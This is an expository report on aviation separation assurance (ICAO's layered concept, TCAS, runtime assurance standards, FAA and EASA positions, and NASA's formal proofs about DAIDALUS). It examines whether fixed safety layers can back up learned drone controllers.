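# Aircraft separation assurance as a precedent for fixed safety layers around learned controllers

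## How aircraft are kept apart, and where a learned controller would sit

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart in flight. Aviation does this in layers. Planners reduce congestion before departure, air traffic controllers steer aircraft clear of each other along the way, and an onboard device sounds an alarm if two aircraft still come dangerously close. The device follows fixed rules written by engineers, which do not change in response to anything the aircraft encounters in service.

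Researchers now train neural networks to keep drones apart, but no one can tell just by reading a network's weights what it will do in every situation. A fixed layer behind the network might make up for that, much as the on-board device makes up for the lapses of controllers and pilots. How far the comparison holds depends on what the existing layers do, and they are less automatic than it suggests.

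### Distances and near misses

A separation minimum is the least distance, horizontal or vertical, that two aircraft must keep. In an operational concept that it put before a conference in 2003, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defined the minima as the displacements that keep the risk of collision at an acceptable level. The figures vary with the quality of the surveillance. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders to controllers, requires 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) between aircraft less than 40 miles from a single airport radar and 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) farther out. The usual en route minimum is also 5 nautical miles. The common vertical minimum is 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). Two aircraft need only meet either the horizontal or the vertical minimum, so an airliner may pass directly over another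 with 1,000 feet between them.

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, which will happen if neither aircraft changes course, speed or height. Controllers work on conflicts because a loss of separation leaves so little time to act. If two airliners fly head-on, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles a minute, so a gap of 5 nautical miles closes in 20 seconds.

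A near mid-air collision is a pass far closer than the separation minimum. Analysts count these passes as a stand-in for collisions because real collisions are too rare to make good statistics. Each study sets its own distance for what counts, which can be 100 metres for small drones.

### Three layers, in order of time

The layers in ICAO's concept are strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. The short-term conflict alert, a warning system for air traffic controllers, works between the last two.

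| Layer | Who acts | How far ahead | Command or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | Airspace designers, traffic flow managers | Mostly before take-off | Command: routes and departure times bind the flight |
| Separation provision | Usually an air traffic controller | Minutes | Command to the pilot |
| Short-term conflict alert | A computer on the ground | Up to about two minutes | Warning to the controller, with no proposed manoeuvre |
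| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | A computer on board, then the pilot | 15 to 35 seconds | Instruction to the pilot, who must fly it |

Strategic planning includes laying out routes and matching flights to the capacity of airports and airspace. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) gives the example of ground delay, a typical measure in which traffic managers hold an aircraft at its departure airport so that it does not add to congestion elsewhere. Planning is meant to keep the load on the next layer within what that layer can handle, and is not expected to remove every conflict.

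ICAO describes separation provision as a loop of four steps: detecting a conflict from present positions and predicted paths, working out a solution, communicating it, and monitoring whether the aircraft carry it out. ICAO calls the agent responsible the "separator" and insists that everyone know beforehand who it is. For an airliner under instrument flight rules, it is the air traffic controller. A light aircraft in good weather may instead fly under visual flight rules, where pilots look out of the window and use their own judgement to stay "well clear" of each other, with no set distance in miles. In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA memorandum, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has ever quantified the collision risk that remains after either process. The aviation community simply accepts it. Anyone who wants a learned controller to be "as safe as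 the present system" therefore has no agreed figure to aim at.

The short-term conflict alert uses radar and other position data to project each aircraft's path, and alerts the air traffic controller when two aircraft may come closer than the separation minimum. It projects only about two minutes ahead because predictions get less accurate with time, and a longer projection would mostly add false alarms. It does not normally suggest a remedy. The controller decides what to do and usually orders a turn, which avoids contradicting the on-board system because that system advises only on climbs and descents.

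Collision avoidance is the last layer, after separation provision. ICAO argues in *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) that any method of separation provision can fail, so there must be a backup that does not depend on the same components. For the same reason, planners may not count collision avoidance towards the level of safety required of separation provision. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, calls it a last resort safety net in its *ACAS Guide* (2025).

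### What TCAS does, and what it leaves to the pilot

The best-known last layer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Large airliners carry version II. About once a second, TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are the radios they use to answer air traffic radar. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply, which usually also contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

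From successive replies the computer finds how fast the gap is shrinking, and divides:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Tau approximates the time left until the two aircraft are nearest to each other, and a similar quotient gives the time until they are at the same height. When both times fall below a first threshold, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. When they fall below a second threshold, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew how to manoeuvre. The thresholds are 40 and 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 48 and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. TCAS uses fixed limits on distance and height instead when the aircraft are closing so slowly that a test of time alone would let them drift together.

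TCAS times its advisories in seconds, so they do not line up with the controller's separation minima. The two airliners meeting head-on close nearly 9 nautical miles in 35 seconds, so the advisory comes some 15 seconds before they would break the 5-mile minimum. In a slow overtake at the same level, the advisory may come only at about 1.1 miles, long after the aircraft have broken that minimum. The layers therefore overlap in time more than a diagram of three separate bands would suggest.

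To choose the manoeuvre, the computer projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and models its own aircraft climbing and descending. It picks the direction that leaves more height between them, with a preference for not crossing the other's level, and then the gentlest instruction that still gives a set margin. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two computers exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses. TCAS is a fixed layer because every threshold and tie-break here is set out in a written standard that an engineer can look up.

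TCAS also relies on the pilot, since it calculates climbs and descents on the assumption that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and settle at 1,500 feet a minute. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. But Airbus, citing a EUROCONTROL study of April 2021, reports that crews reacted correctly in only 58.7% of cases. In another 29.8% they changed the flight path but fell short of the target, and in the remaining 11.5% they did nothing, overreacted or sometimes went the wrong way. They reacted correctly to only 33.7% of plain "climb" and "descend" advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who assessed compliance from radar recordings over the core of Europe, also found that every day some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only.

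Contrary to the popular picture, a computer usually does not take the controls when people fail. One exception is an Airbus mode in which the autopilot flies the advisory. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a requirements document from Europe's air traffic research programme, proposed extending automatic responses to all TCAS-equipped aircraft because pilots seldom respond exactly as modelled in the logic. Even then, as the pilots' federation IFALPA describes the system, the pilot can choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The FAA's guidance to operators states that collision avoidance equipment takes away none of the crew's responsibility and does not by itself ensure safe separation in every case.

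The precedent is also narrow in the aircraft it covers. The European Union (2025) requires TCAS II, or its newer relative ACAS Xa, on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. The rule exempts unmanned aircraft, which are the focus of most current work on learned separation.

### A controller that learned its behaviour

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training. Designers choose what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as success, but they do not write the rules it follows. Engineers freeze it before use, so it does not learn in service.

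*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes a simulated delivery drone that follows a fixed route at a cruising speed of 20 metres a second. Other drones broadcast their positions, headings and speeds. At each decision step, a neural network takes in these broadcasts and the drone's own state, then chooses whether to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. Each change in speed is about 2.6 metres a second. The drone cannot turn or climb to avoid other drones. Zongo and Wei count any pass within 100 metres as a near mid-air collision.

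Suppose, with these figures, that two drones approach a right-angled crossing, each 400 metres away and at cruising speed. If neither acts, they arrive together after 20 seconds. If one slows down once and then holds its new speed, they pass about 39 metres apart. Slowing in two successive seconds gives about 80 metres, which is still too close, and slowing in a third clears the limit, at about 125. If both drones slow down by the same amount, they still meet at the crossing. TCAS coordinates the aircraft with messages and a tie-break, whereas the network has to learn from experience how the drones should give way to each other.

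It gets the experience by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator over millions of interactions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses the same three actions, with penalties for unsafe separation and for breaking the speed limits. It also applies a penalty whenever the drone switches from one action to another and whenever it does anything but hold, since frequent speed changes can destabilise a drone that carries a payload.

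All of these are added into one total. A close pass carries a large penalty, but nothing in the reward forbids it, and the finished controller has no rule requiring it to stay 100 metres away. Zongo and Wei similarly describe the safe behaviour as emerging from the rewards and not from an explicit constraint. In their simulations, with accurate position data, near mid-air collisions fall almost to zero. That result is an average over the traffic they simulated, so it does not establish what the network would do in an encounter the simulator never produced.

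### Where learning could enter

Most of this research puts the learned controller in the separation provision layer, where it may sit on the aircraft, as with the delivery drone, or do the work of an air traffic controller. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) has a learned system issue speed advisories (reduce, hold, increase) to aircraft in a low-altitude sector. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trains a network to instruct aircraft under the ordinary 5-mile separation standard, with a penalty that rises steeply as the projected distance between aircraft nears 5 miles. Wing and colleagues see a gap in this layer. Automated planning services for drones and sensor-based avoidance are both advancing, but humans still handle the separation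 provision between them, and no existing rule lets an operator hand it to automation alone.

A learned component could also be used in the last layer, collision avoidance. Katz et al. (2025) review airborne collision avoidance and focus mainly on the two systems that regulators have accepted, TCAS and its successor ACAS X. ACAS X stores its advice in large tables, which a neural network can replace. Because no further layer backs up collision avoidance, any check on the network must be part of the same layer or be completed before the flight.

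With small drones, even the two places are harder to tell apart. An airliner that loses its 5-mile separation is still kilometres from a near mid-air collision, which leaves TCAS room to act. Zongo and Wei set both the separation minimum and the near mid-air collision distance at 100 metres. Two of their drones meeting head-on at cruising speed would cover that distance in two and a half seconds. A fixed layer for such traffic would have to act before the minimum is lost, while the learned controller is still resolving the same conflict, and the two could interfere with each other.

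### Two claims

The case for putting a fixed layer behind a learned controller rests on two claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that engineers can verify that a fixed layer keeps its safety margin even when they cannot verify this for the learned controller in front of it. This seems plausible, since written rules can be proved correct or checked exhaustively in a way that millions of trained weights usually cannot. But a proof holds only under its assumptions. For TCAS, these would include a working transponder on the other aircraft and a pilot who responds in five seconds. For a drone, they would include accurate position data, which the fixed layer may well share with the learned controller, so one false signal could defeat both (a common-cause failure).

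The other claim is that aviation's history shows a layer of this kind is enough. Evidence for that would have to come from encounters, flight tests, years of service and accidents. Even a perfect proof would not supply it, because a verified layer might still act too late or too seldom to make a learned controller safe. The airline record also comes from a last layer that backs up a competent human who is already keeping aircraft apart. On short and medium routes, an aircraft gets a resolution advisory about once in 1,000 flight hours. That record provides no direct evidence of how the same layer would perform with a controller that needed it far more often.

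## What aviation rules and standards allow a safety layer to count for

Under ICAO's 2003 operational concept, collision avoidance systems are "not included in determining the calculated level of safety required ...". A regulator approving a controller that keeps aircraft apart therefore cannot tolerate more mistakes from it, even if a good collision avoidance system would catch most of them.

Separation provision therefore has to reach its required level of safety alone. If the requirement were at most one collision course in 100,000 flight hours, a controller that created one every 1,000 hours would fail, whether it was a person or a neural network and however reliable the device behind it. Aviation's own planning concept does not allow a good monitor to compensate for a weak controller, which weakens the case for citing aviation as a precedent for doing so with a learned controller.

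### What ICAO credits, and to whom

ICAO explained the rule in a short paper for the same conference. Some people wanted to justify the cost of collision avoidance equipment by reducing the separation minima, so that more aircraft could fit into the same airspace. ICAO instead justified the cost by counting the equipment towards the safety of air traffic management as a whole. Separation provision therefore has its own level of safety, calculated without the equipment, and the whole system has another. The paper gives no figure for either level.

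ICAO also wants separation provision and collision avoidance to be independent and compatible. They are independent if neither needs the other to operate, although one may receive information about what the other is doing. They are compatible if neither undermines the other and separation provision, when it works correctly, does not trigger collision avoidance. By the compatibility test, frequent interventions count against the controller. If a fixed layer stepped in 500 times and prevented 499 near misses, it would be effective, but the number of interventions would show that the separation function was working poorly.

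The last layer, collision avoidance, can be needed even when nobody has made a mistake. ICAO gives the example of a component failure that increases the separation minimum for everyone. If a radar fault raised the minimum from 3 to 5 nautical miles, two aircraft flying properly 4 miles apart would then be too close. ICAO expects collision avoidance to protect aircraft in this situation.

The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, backed the rule. Its *Conflict Management* (2003) argues that separation minima should not depend on whether collision avoidance is available, in the air or on the ground. IFATCA also argues that separation is more than early collision avoidance. A collision avoidance system deals only with the imminent threat. A controller who turns one aircraft away from another must also keep it clear of other traffic and hazards such as a live firing area, without disrupting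 the flow of arrivals. A fixed layer that intervened often would be taking on work it was not designed to do.

IFATCA is equally wary of using people as the fallback, and calls it a mistaken belief that air traffic controllers can take back responsibility for separation at any time. If a crew is keeping a smaller distance than the controller's screen can resolve, the controller may not be able to tell the two aircraft's relative positions. Rescuing one aircraft may also take the controller's attention from many others. Both problems would be worse for a person taking over from a learned controller in dense drone traffic.

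### The case for counting the whole system

Peter Brooker, a researcher on air traffic safety, has argued for judging the system as a whole, including its safety nets. His argument has considerable merit, because passengers care whether aircraft collide, and an estimate that leaves out a working layer overstates the danger. Such an estimate can also lead an authority to spend money on a small improvement in separation provision when a better last layer would have saved more lives.

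ICAO does not really dispute this, since it counts collision avoidance toward the safety of the whole system. The disagreement is over whether a strong last layer can justify a weaker layer before it. That depends on how independently the two layers fail, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows.

Take a controller that creates a collision course once in 1,000 flight hours, and a backstop that fails 1 time in 100. If the two kinds of failure have nothing to do with each other, the chances multiply:

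1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per flight hour

Now suppose that one controller failure in ten comes from bad data, such as a false position, that also blinds the backstop. In those cases the backstop always fails. In the other nine it fails 1 time in 100, as before:

1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per flight hour

That is about 1.1 in 10,000 hours, or eleven times worse, even though neither the controller nor the backstop is less reliable in the ordinary case. The table keeps the controller's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 hours and varies the other assumptions.

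| Controller failures that also blind the backstop | Backstop failures in the remaining cases | Unresolved collision courses per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |

The backstop in the last row is ten times better than in the row above, but the risk is only about 7% lower. Giving the backstop its own source of position data would reduce the risk far more. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because an engineer who tests the backstop on thousands of encounters with good data will measure the 1-in-100 figure correctly but learn nothing about the shared failures.

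The same calculation shows why ICAO's rule is useful. If the controller has to reach 1 in 100,000 hours alone, only about 1.1 collision courses in a million hours go unresolved, even when one in ten of its failures is shared with the safety layer. The rule therefore protects against a dependence that nobody has noticed or measured. But it is hard to meet with a learned controller, because the designer must show that the network meets the full requirement by itself.

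Even TCAS is not completely independent of air traffic control, the layer that acts before it. A wrong satellite position does not affect its distance measurements, but a faulty altitude report from the other aircraft's transponder can give both TCAS and the air traffic controller the wrong altitude. Safety layers on small drones that broadcast their satellite positions share much more data, so one false position can affect the drone's own calculations and those of every neighbour that receives the broadcast.

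### A backstop inside the layer

Under ICAO's rule, a designer can count a fixed layer only by building it into the separation function. The learned controller, a monitor and a fallback controller would then form a single system, which would have to reach the safety level required of separation provision. ICAO's wording does not prohibit this. But the fixed part would have to act early enough to preserve the separation minimum, not just to avoid a collision. A separate collision avoidance system would still be needed as a backup, and it would not count toward the required safety level.

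A design of this kind is called runtime assurance, and it has a published standard, ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Manufacturers can use ASTM's standards as evidence for regulators. The 2017 edition of F3269 covered only unmanned aircraft, but the title of the current edition drops that limit. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the thinking behind the revision in a paper.

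ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual way of approving aviation software. In design-time assurance, the developer shows before flight that the program meets its requirements and that it does nothing else. Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) how developers check for unintended behavior. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test has exercised, since it may do something the requirements don't call for. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because no part of its code corresponds to a particular requirement. Runtime assurance allows for unintended behavior in the network and tries to keep it from causing harm.

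F3269 treats the parts of such a system very differently:

- The untrusted function can be one that its makers never developed to traditional aerospace standards, including a product bought off the shelf.
- The runtime assurance components, among them the monitor and the fallback, must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment of the aircraft sets.
- The designer must also work out the boundaries of safe behaviour and how much of it the runtime assurance system covers.

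A design assurance level states how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. The five levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. If the assessment of a delivery drone called for level C, the monitor, the switch and the fallback would have to meet that level, but the neural network would not, because the safety argument no longer depends on it. This arrangement is attractive because engineers can apply the demanding methods to perhaps a few hundred lines of rules instead of millions of weights.

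### Whether the fixed part is really simpler

This arrangement helps only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer doubts that they always will be. The monitor can check the network's inputs (for example, whether the traffic is unlike the training data), its internal activity, its outputs, or the state of the aircraft. It is simple to check whether an aircraft has left its permitted area, but checking whether a speed change now will leave enough room among twelve other moving aircraft in 20 seconds is close to solving the separation problem again. Exactly when the monitor should switch to the fallback is a question for mathematical proof.

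In Cofer's demonstration, which took place on the ground, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guided the steering. Three conventional monitors made their own estimates from satellite navigation, image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relied on whichever monitor reported the highest confidence. It could then let the network keep steering, slow the aircraft down or stop it. The team deliberately trained the network badly, for instance on morning images only, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The system intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

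Slowing down was a clever middle option, because it shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. But the last resort was to halt, which an aeroplane in flight cannot do. Its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that stays safe among other aircraft, some of which may be running their own fallbacks. A small drone that can hover could still use stopping as its fallback, provided no other aircraft is close behind it.

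The three monitors were also less independent than they looked. The system used the image-processing estimate to reset the satellite-based one, and started the inertial estimate from whichever of the other two was better. An error in the images could therefore affect all three monitors, and the neural network also depended on images.

Cofer's slides also record an ambitious goal for the standard at the time of the 2017 edition, which was for the FAA to accept monitors built to it as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex function after certification without having the vehicle recertified. This would be useful for a learned controller, which engineers may want to retrain every few months. But by the arithmetic above, if a new version of the network created collision courses ten times as often, ten times as many would get past an imperfect backstop, even though the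 backstop itself had not changed. A fixed layer whose proof covers every possible command from the network would avoid this problem, but only while the assumptions of the proof held.

### What the FAA accepts so far

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, dated July 2024, separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A company can check a frozen network once, as part of the design. It may collect data in service and retrain the network, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no single version to check. The FAA gave it a low priority and expected it to remain at an early stage of research for more than three years. The learned controllers in the separation studies are all frozen, so they belong to the class that is easier to assure.

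Assuring a neural network is still an unsolved problem. In conventional engineering, each requirement leads to more detailed ones. "Stay 100 metres from other drones" might become "detect a conflict 20 seconds ahead", then a formula, then code, and an inspector can follow the chain in either direction. According to the FAA, learning breaks this chain because there are no intermediate steps to explain how the network's numerical weights relate to the top-level requirement. The usual failure analysis is also harder, since engineers may be unable to list the ways a network could misbehave. The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the network by itself, followed by further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

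The roadmap lists runtime assurance as a subject for research. The FAA wanted to know whether the designers had correctly built the model that judges the output, and how much confidence anyone could have in the claim that the secondary system guarantees safety. The most awkward question was why the secondary system is only the backup if it can guarantee safe behaviour.

Cofer's taxiing aircraft suggests an answer to the FAA's question. A system that stops whenever it is in doubt can be very safe but hardly any use, so the learned part supplies the performance and the fixed part sets the limits. For separation, the equivalent would be a fallback that keeps drones apart by delaying or diverting them so much that few deliveries arrive on time. The operator would want such a fallback to intervene less, because every unnecessary intervention disrupts deliveries. If the fallback could keep drones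 apart without much disruption, the FAA's question would remain unanswered.

The FAA planned to gain experience where failure does the least harm, and called small drones ideal for this. It thought level D, the second lowest, might be enough for systems on them, even those whose failure could lead to loss of control. That helps researchers working on learned separation for drones, but approval at level D would be little evidence that a similar system could be approved for airliners or air taxis. The FAA estimated in its roadmap that agreed international methods for highly critical learned systems were three to five years away, so 2027 at the earliest, and only if industry and governments made a focused effort.

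ACAS X has features of both learned and fixed systems. The FAA describes its risk models as a product of machine learning, and a computer calculated its tables of advice in advance, whereas engineers wrote the rules of TCAS themselves. But the ACAS X tables do not change in flight, and an engineer can look up any entry, which they cannot do with a neural network's reasons for an action.

Two reports for the FAA have appeared since. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) lists runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk and collision avoidance as a promising use of AI. But it also calls for new standards and certification processes written for AI, and for significant advances in assurance methods. Its conclusions come from a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024.

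The July report tries a different kind of argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues, from General Electric's aerospace and research companies, set out in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) how one might justify a learned system at level A, the strictest. They organise the case around what the FAA and NASA call Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the stated behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
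- Correctness: the system behaves as stated in the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- Innocuity: whatever else it does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA's roadmap had identified innocuity, the property a monitor is meant to secure, as the largest challenge for AI. The runway system is an example devised to test the argument, not a certified product. The report covers only networks trained by supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, whereas the drone controllers described earlier were trained by reinforcement learning. Paul and colleagues think their arguments may adapt to other techniques, but they have not yet made them for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

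### Europe's proposal and the missing joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it responded to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications would first cover the parts of aviation that the Act singles out, and are meant to allow extension to others later. EASA still presented them as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). A third edition of the agency's AI guidance, published in June 2026, was also only a proposal.

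EASA sorts AI systems by their relation to the people who use them:

| Level | What the AI does | A possible example in separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded radar tracks |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Suggesting a turn to an air traffic controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, under human oversight | Sending speed changes to drones while a person supervises |
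| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A delivery drone that keeps its own distance |

The illustrative examples do not come from EASA. The levels describe who is in charge, not how much harm a failure could do, so a designer cannot use the level alone to decide how strong a backstop to build. EASA handles that separately, by asking for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system.

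To reduce risk, the September paper calls for tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and for in-service monitoring to detect falling performance or changes in the data. The people involved need a workable way to notice trouble, override the system and recover. EASA adds that a human in the loop is not enough on its own, which is consistent with IFATCA's 2003 warning. The paper does not call for an automatic fallback controller.

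Under aviation standards, a software tool that a company uses in its work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on the output unchecked, the tool must be qualified. Runtime assurance makes a similar exchange in flight, checking a controller's commands so that the controller itself needs less assurance. But while an engineer who rejects a tool's output can start again the next day, a monitor that rejects a command must have a safe alternative ready within seconds.

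Both regulators hope to use standards written by industry. SAE International and EUROCAE, which produce many of aviation's technical standards, have been working together on one for learned systems. The FAA's 2024 roadmap listed it with no completion date.

### The AI tool already in the system

While this work goes on, the FAA has put an AI system into use. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART, began limited operation around Washington on 21 September 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026), it combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find congestion hours or days ahead. In June, the Department of Transportation (2026) announced that the FAA had awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence, for a tool to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

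SMART gives no separation instructions. Specialists in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The command centre passes them to the facilities handling the airspace concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. A typical result is a new route for a flight. The FAA counted 180 such reroutes by 10 November, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (about 300 litres) each.

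The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a tool that identifies "potential conflicts" before they occur. Here, the term means clashes between schedules, weather and airport capacity, rather than aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together. The sheet calls SMART a planning layer and leaves air traffic controllers responsible for separation. In ICAO's scheme, the tool belongs to strategic conflict management. It can affect safety indirectly, because bad planning would send controllers more traffic than they can handle, but a controller and then TCAS can still prevent its mistakes from leading to a collision.

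SMART's approval is therefore no precedent for a learned controller, and the evidence behind it is disputed. In a letter of 9 October, members of Congress complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). A month later, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received nothing substantive to prove proper validation, and asked what would keep traffic moving safely if the software went down. Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure had stopped departures across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

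The FAA's 2024 roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems. The FAA expressly excluded the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, so the roadmap would not have settled the argument.

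## Proofs about fixed conflict detectors and the switch to a safe controller

A computer can calculate from the positions and velocities of two aircraft whether they will come too close, and when. The calculation takes a few lines of geometry, so engineers can prove that it is correct for all positions and velocities, which testing could never show. To put a fixed layer behind a learned controller, they must also prove that the layer takes over early enough for its manoeuvre to work.

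### The geometry of a conflict

Suppose two drones fly nearly head-on at the same height, each at 20 metres a second. They are 800 metres apart along the direction of flight, and the second drone's path lies 30 metres to the left of the first drone's. The separation minimum is 100 metres.

Only the relative position s and the relative velocity v matter. Seen from the first drone, the second is 800 metres ahead and 30 metres to the left, so s = (800, 30). It approaches at 40 metres a second, the sum of the two speeds, so v = (−40, 0). If neither drone manoeuvres, their relative position after t seconds is s + tv, and they are nearest to each other at

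time to closest approach = −(s · v) ÷ |v|² = 32,000 ÷ 1,600 = 20 seconds

s · v is the product of the two forward components plus the product of the two sideways components. After 20 seconds the forward gap is zero, so the miss distance is the sideways gap of 30 metres. This is less than 100 metres, so the drones are in conflict.

The drones lose separation when the distance between them falls to 100 metres, which happens before their closest approach. They are 30 metres apart sideways, so the forward gap at that moment is √(100² − 30²) = 95.4 metres. The gap shrinks from 800 metres to 95.4 at 40 metres a second, which takes 17.6 seconds. By the same calculation, the drones are 100 metres apart again 22.4 seconds after the start.

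The delivery drone described earlier, which can only change speed, could not resolve this conflict. If it slows down, the other drone approaches along the same line and still passes 30 metres away. A fallback therefore has to move the drone sideways or vertically. Suppose the first drone can move right at 10 metres a second while keeping its forward speed. It needs another 70 metres of sideways separation, which takes 7 seconds, so it must start no later than 17.6 − 7 = 10.6 seconds from now.

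This deadline is a little cautious because it requires the full 100 metres of sideways room when the drones still have a forward gap of 95 metres. An exact calculation that accounts for the slanted path of the sidestep shows that the drone can wait until 12.7 seconds. Designers often accept a fallback that intervenes sooner than it has to because a simple rule is easier to prove and quicker to compute.

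### What NASA has proved about DAIDALUS

NASA's Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS) does these calculations in three dimensions. It is the reference implementation for DO-365, a drone standard from the US standards body RTCA, and other organisations benchmark their own systems against it.

DAIDALUS protects a "well clear" volume around the aircraft. Pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear, but software needs a formula. According to NASA's documentation, two aircraft are well clear as long as certain distances and times stay outside set thresholds. Because the formula uses times, which are similar to those in TCAS, an aircraft that is closing fast breaches the volume from farther away. The 100-metre circle in the drone example is simpler because it depends only on distance.

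Proof helped to choose the formula. A research panel was comparing several candidates, at first with experiments and pilots' opinions. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, describes how NASA's group wrote down the properties that a good definition should have. It then tested the candidates in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks every step of a proof. Four of the properties were:

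- Symmetry: both aircraft reach the same verdict, so neither carries more of the burden.
- Local convexity: if both fly straight, they lose well clear at most once, so an alert does not vanish and then come back.
- Convergence: any such loss includes the moment of closest approach, so the alert does not end too soon.
- Extensibility: smaller thresholds give a smaller volume inside the larger one, so alerts grow more severe in order.

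The 100-metre circle has all four properties. The distance is the same from either drone, the single period of lost separation runs from 17.6 to 22.4 seconds, and the closest approach, at 20 seconds, falls inside it. The drones would breach a larger, 150-metre warning circle earlier, at 16.3 seconds. Not every proposal had these properties. In a presentation on DAIDALUS, NASA reports that formal checks of this kind helped to discard two of the three proposed definitions. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) describes how analysis later explained and corrected unexpected behaviour in the alerts, and how the standards body adopted the resulting recommendation.

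Dutle lists three results about DAIDALUS that PVS has checked. The detector reports a loss of well clear at a given time exactly when the aircraft are projected to be too close at that time. If the program marks a manoeuvre as free of conflict, an aircraft that follows it will meet no conflict within the lookahead time. The program issues an alert exactly when its guidance rules out the present course.

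The guidance is given as bands, which are ranges of heading, speed, climb rate or altitude to avoid. In the two-drone example, if the first drone could turn instantly and then hold its new course, it would have to turn at least 10 degrees right, away from the other drone's path, or at least 19 degrees left, across it, to stay separated. The headings in between form the band, since each leads to a loss of separation. The speed band covers every possible value.

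All three results concern projected paths, which assume that the other aircraft holds its course and speed. They also apply to a mathematical model, while drones run Java or C++ code. NASA runs the model and the code on the same inputs and compares the answers. This testing provides good evidence, but it could miss a rare input. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also turn a miss distance of just under 100 metres into one of just over. NASA has built tools that put a proven limit on such errors and generate C code to match.

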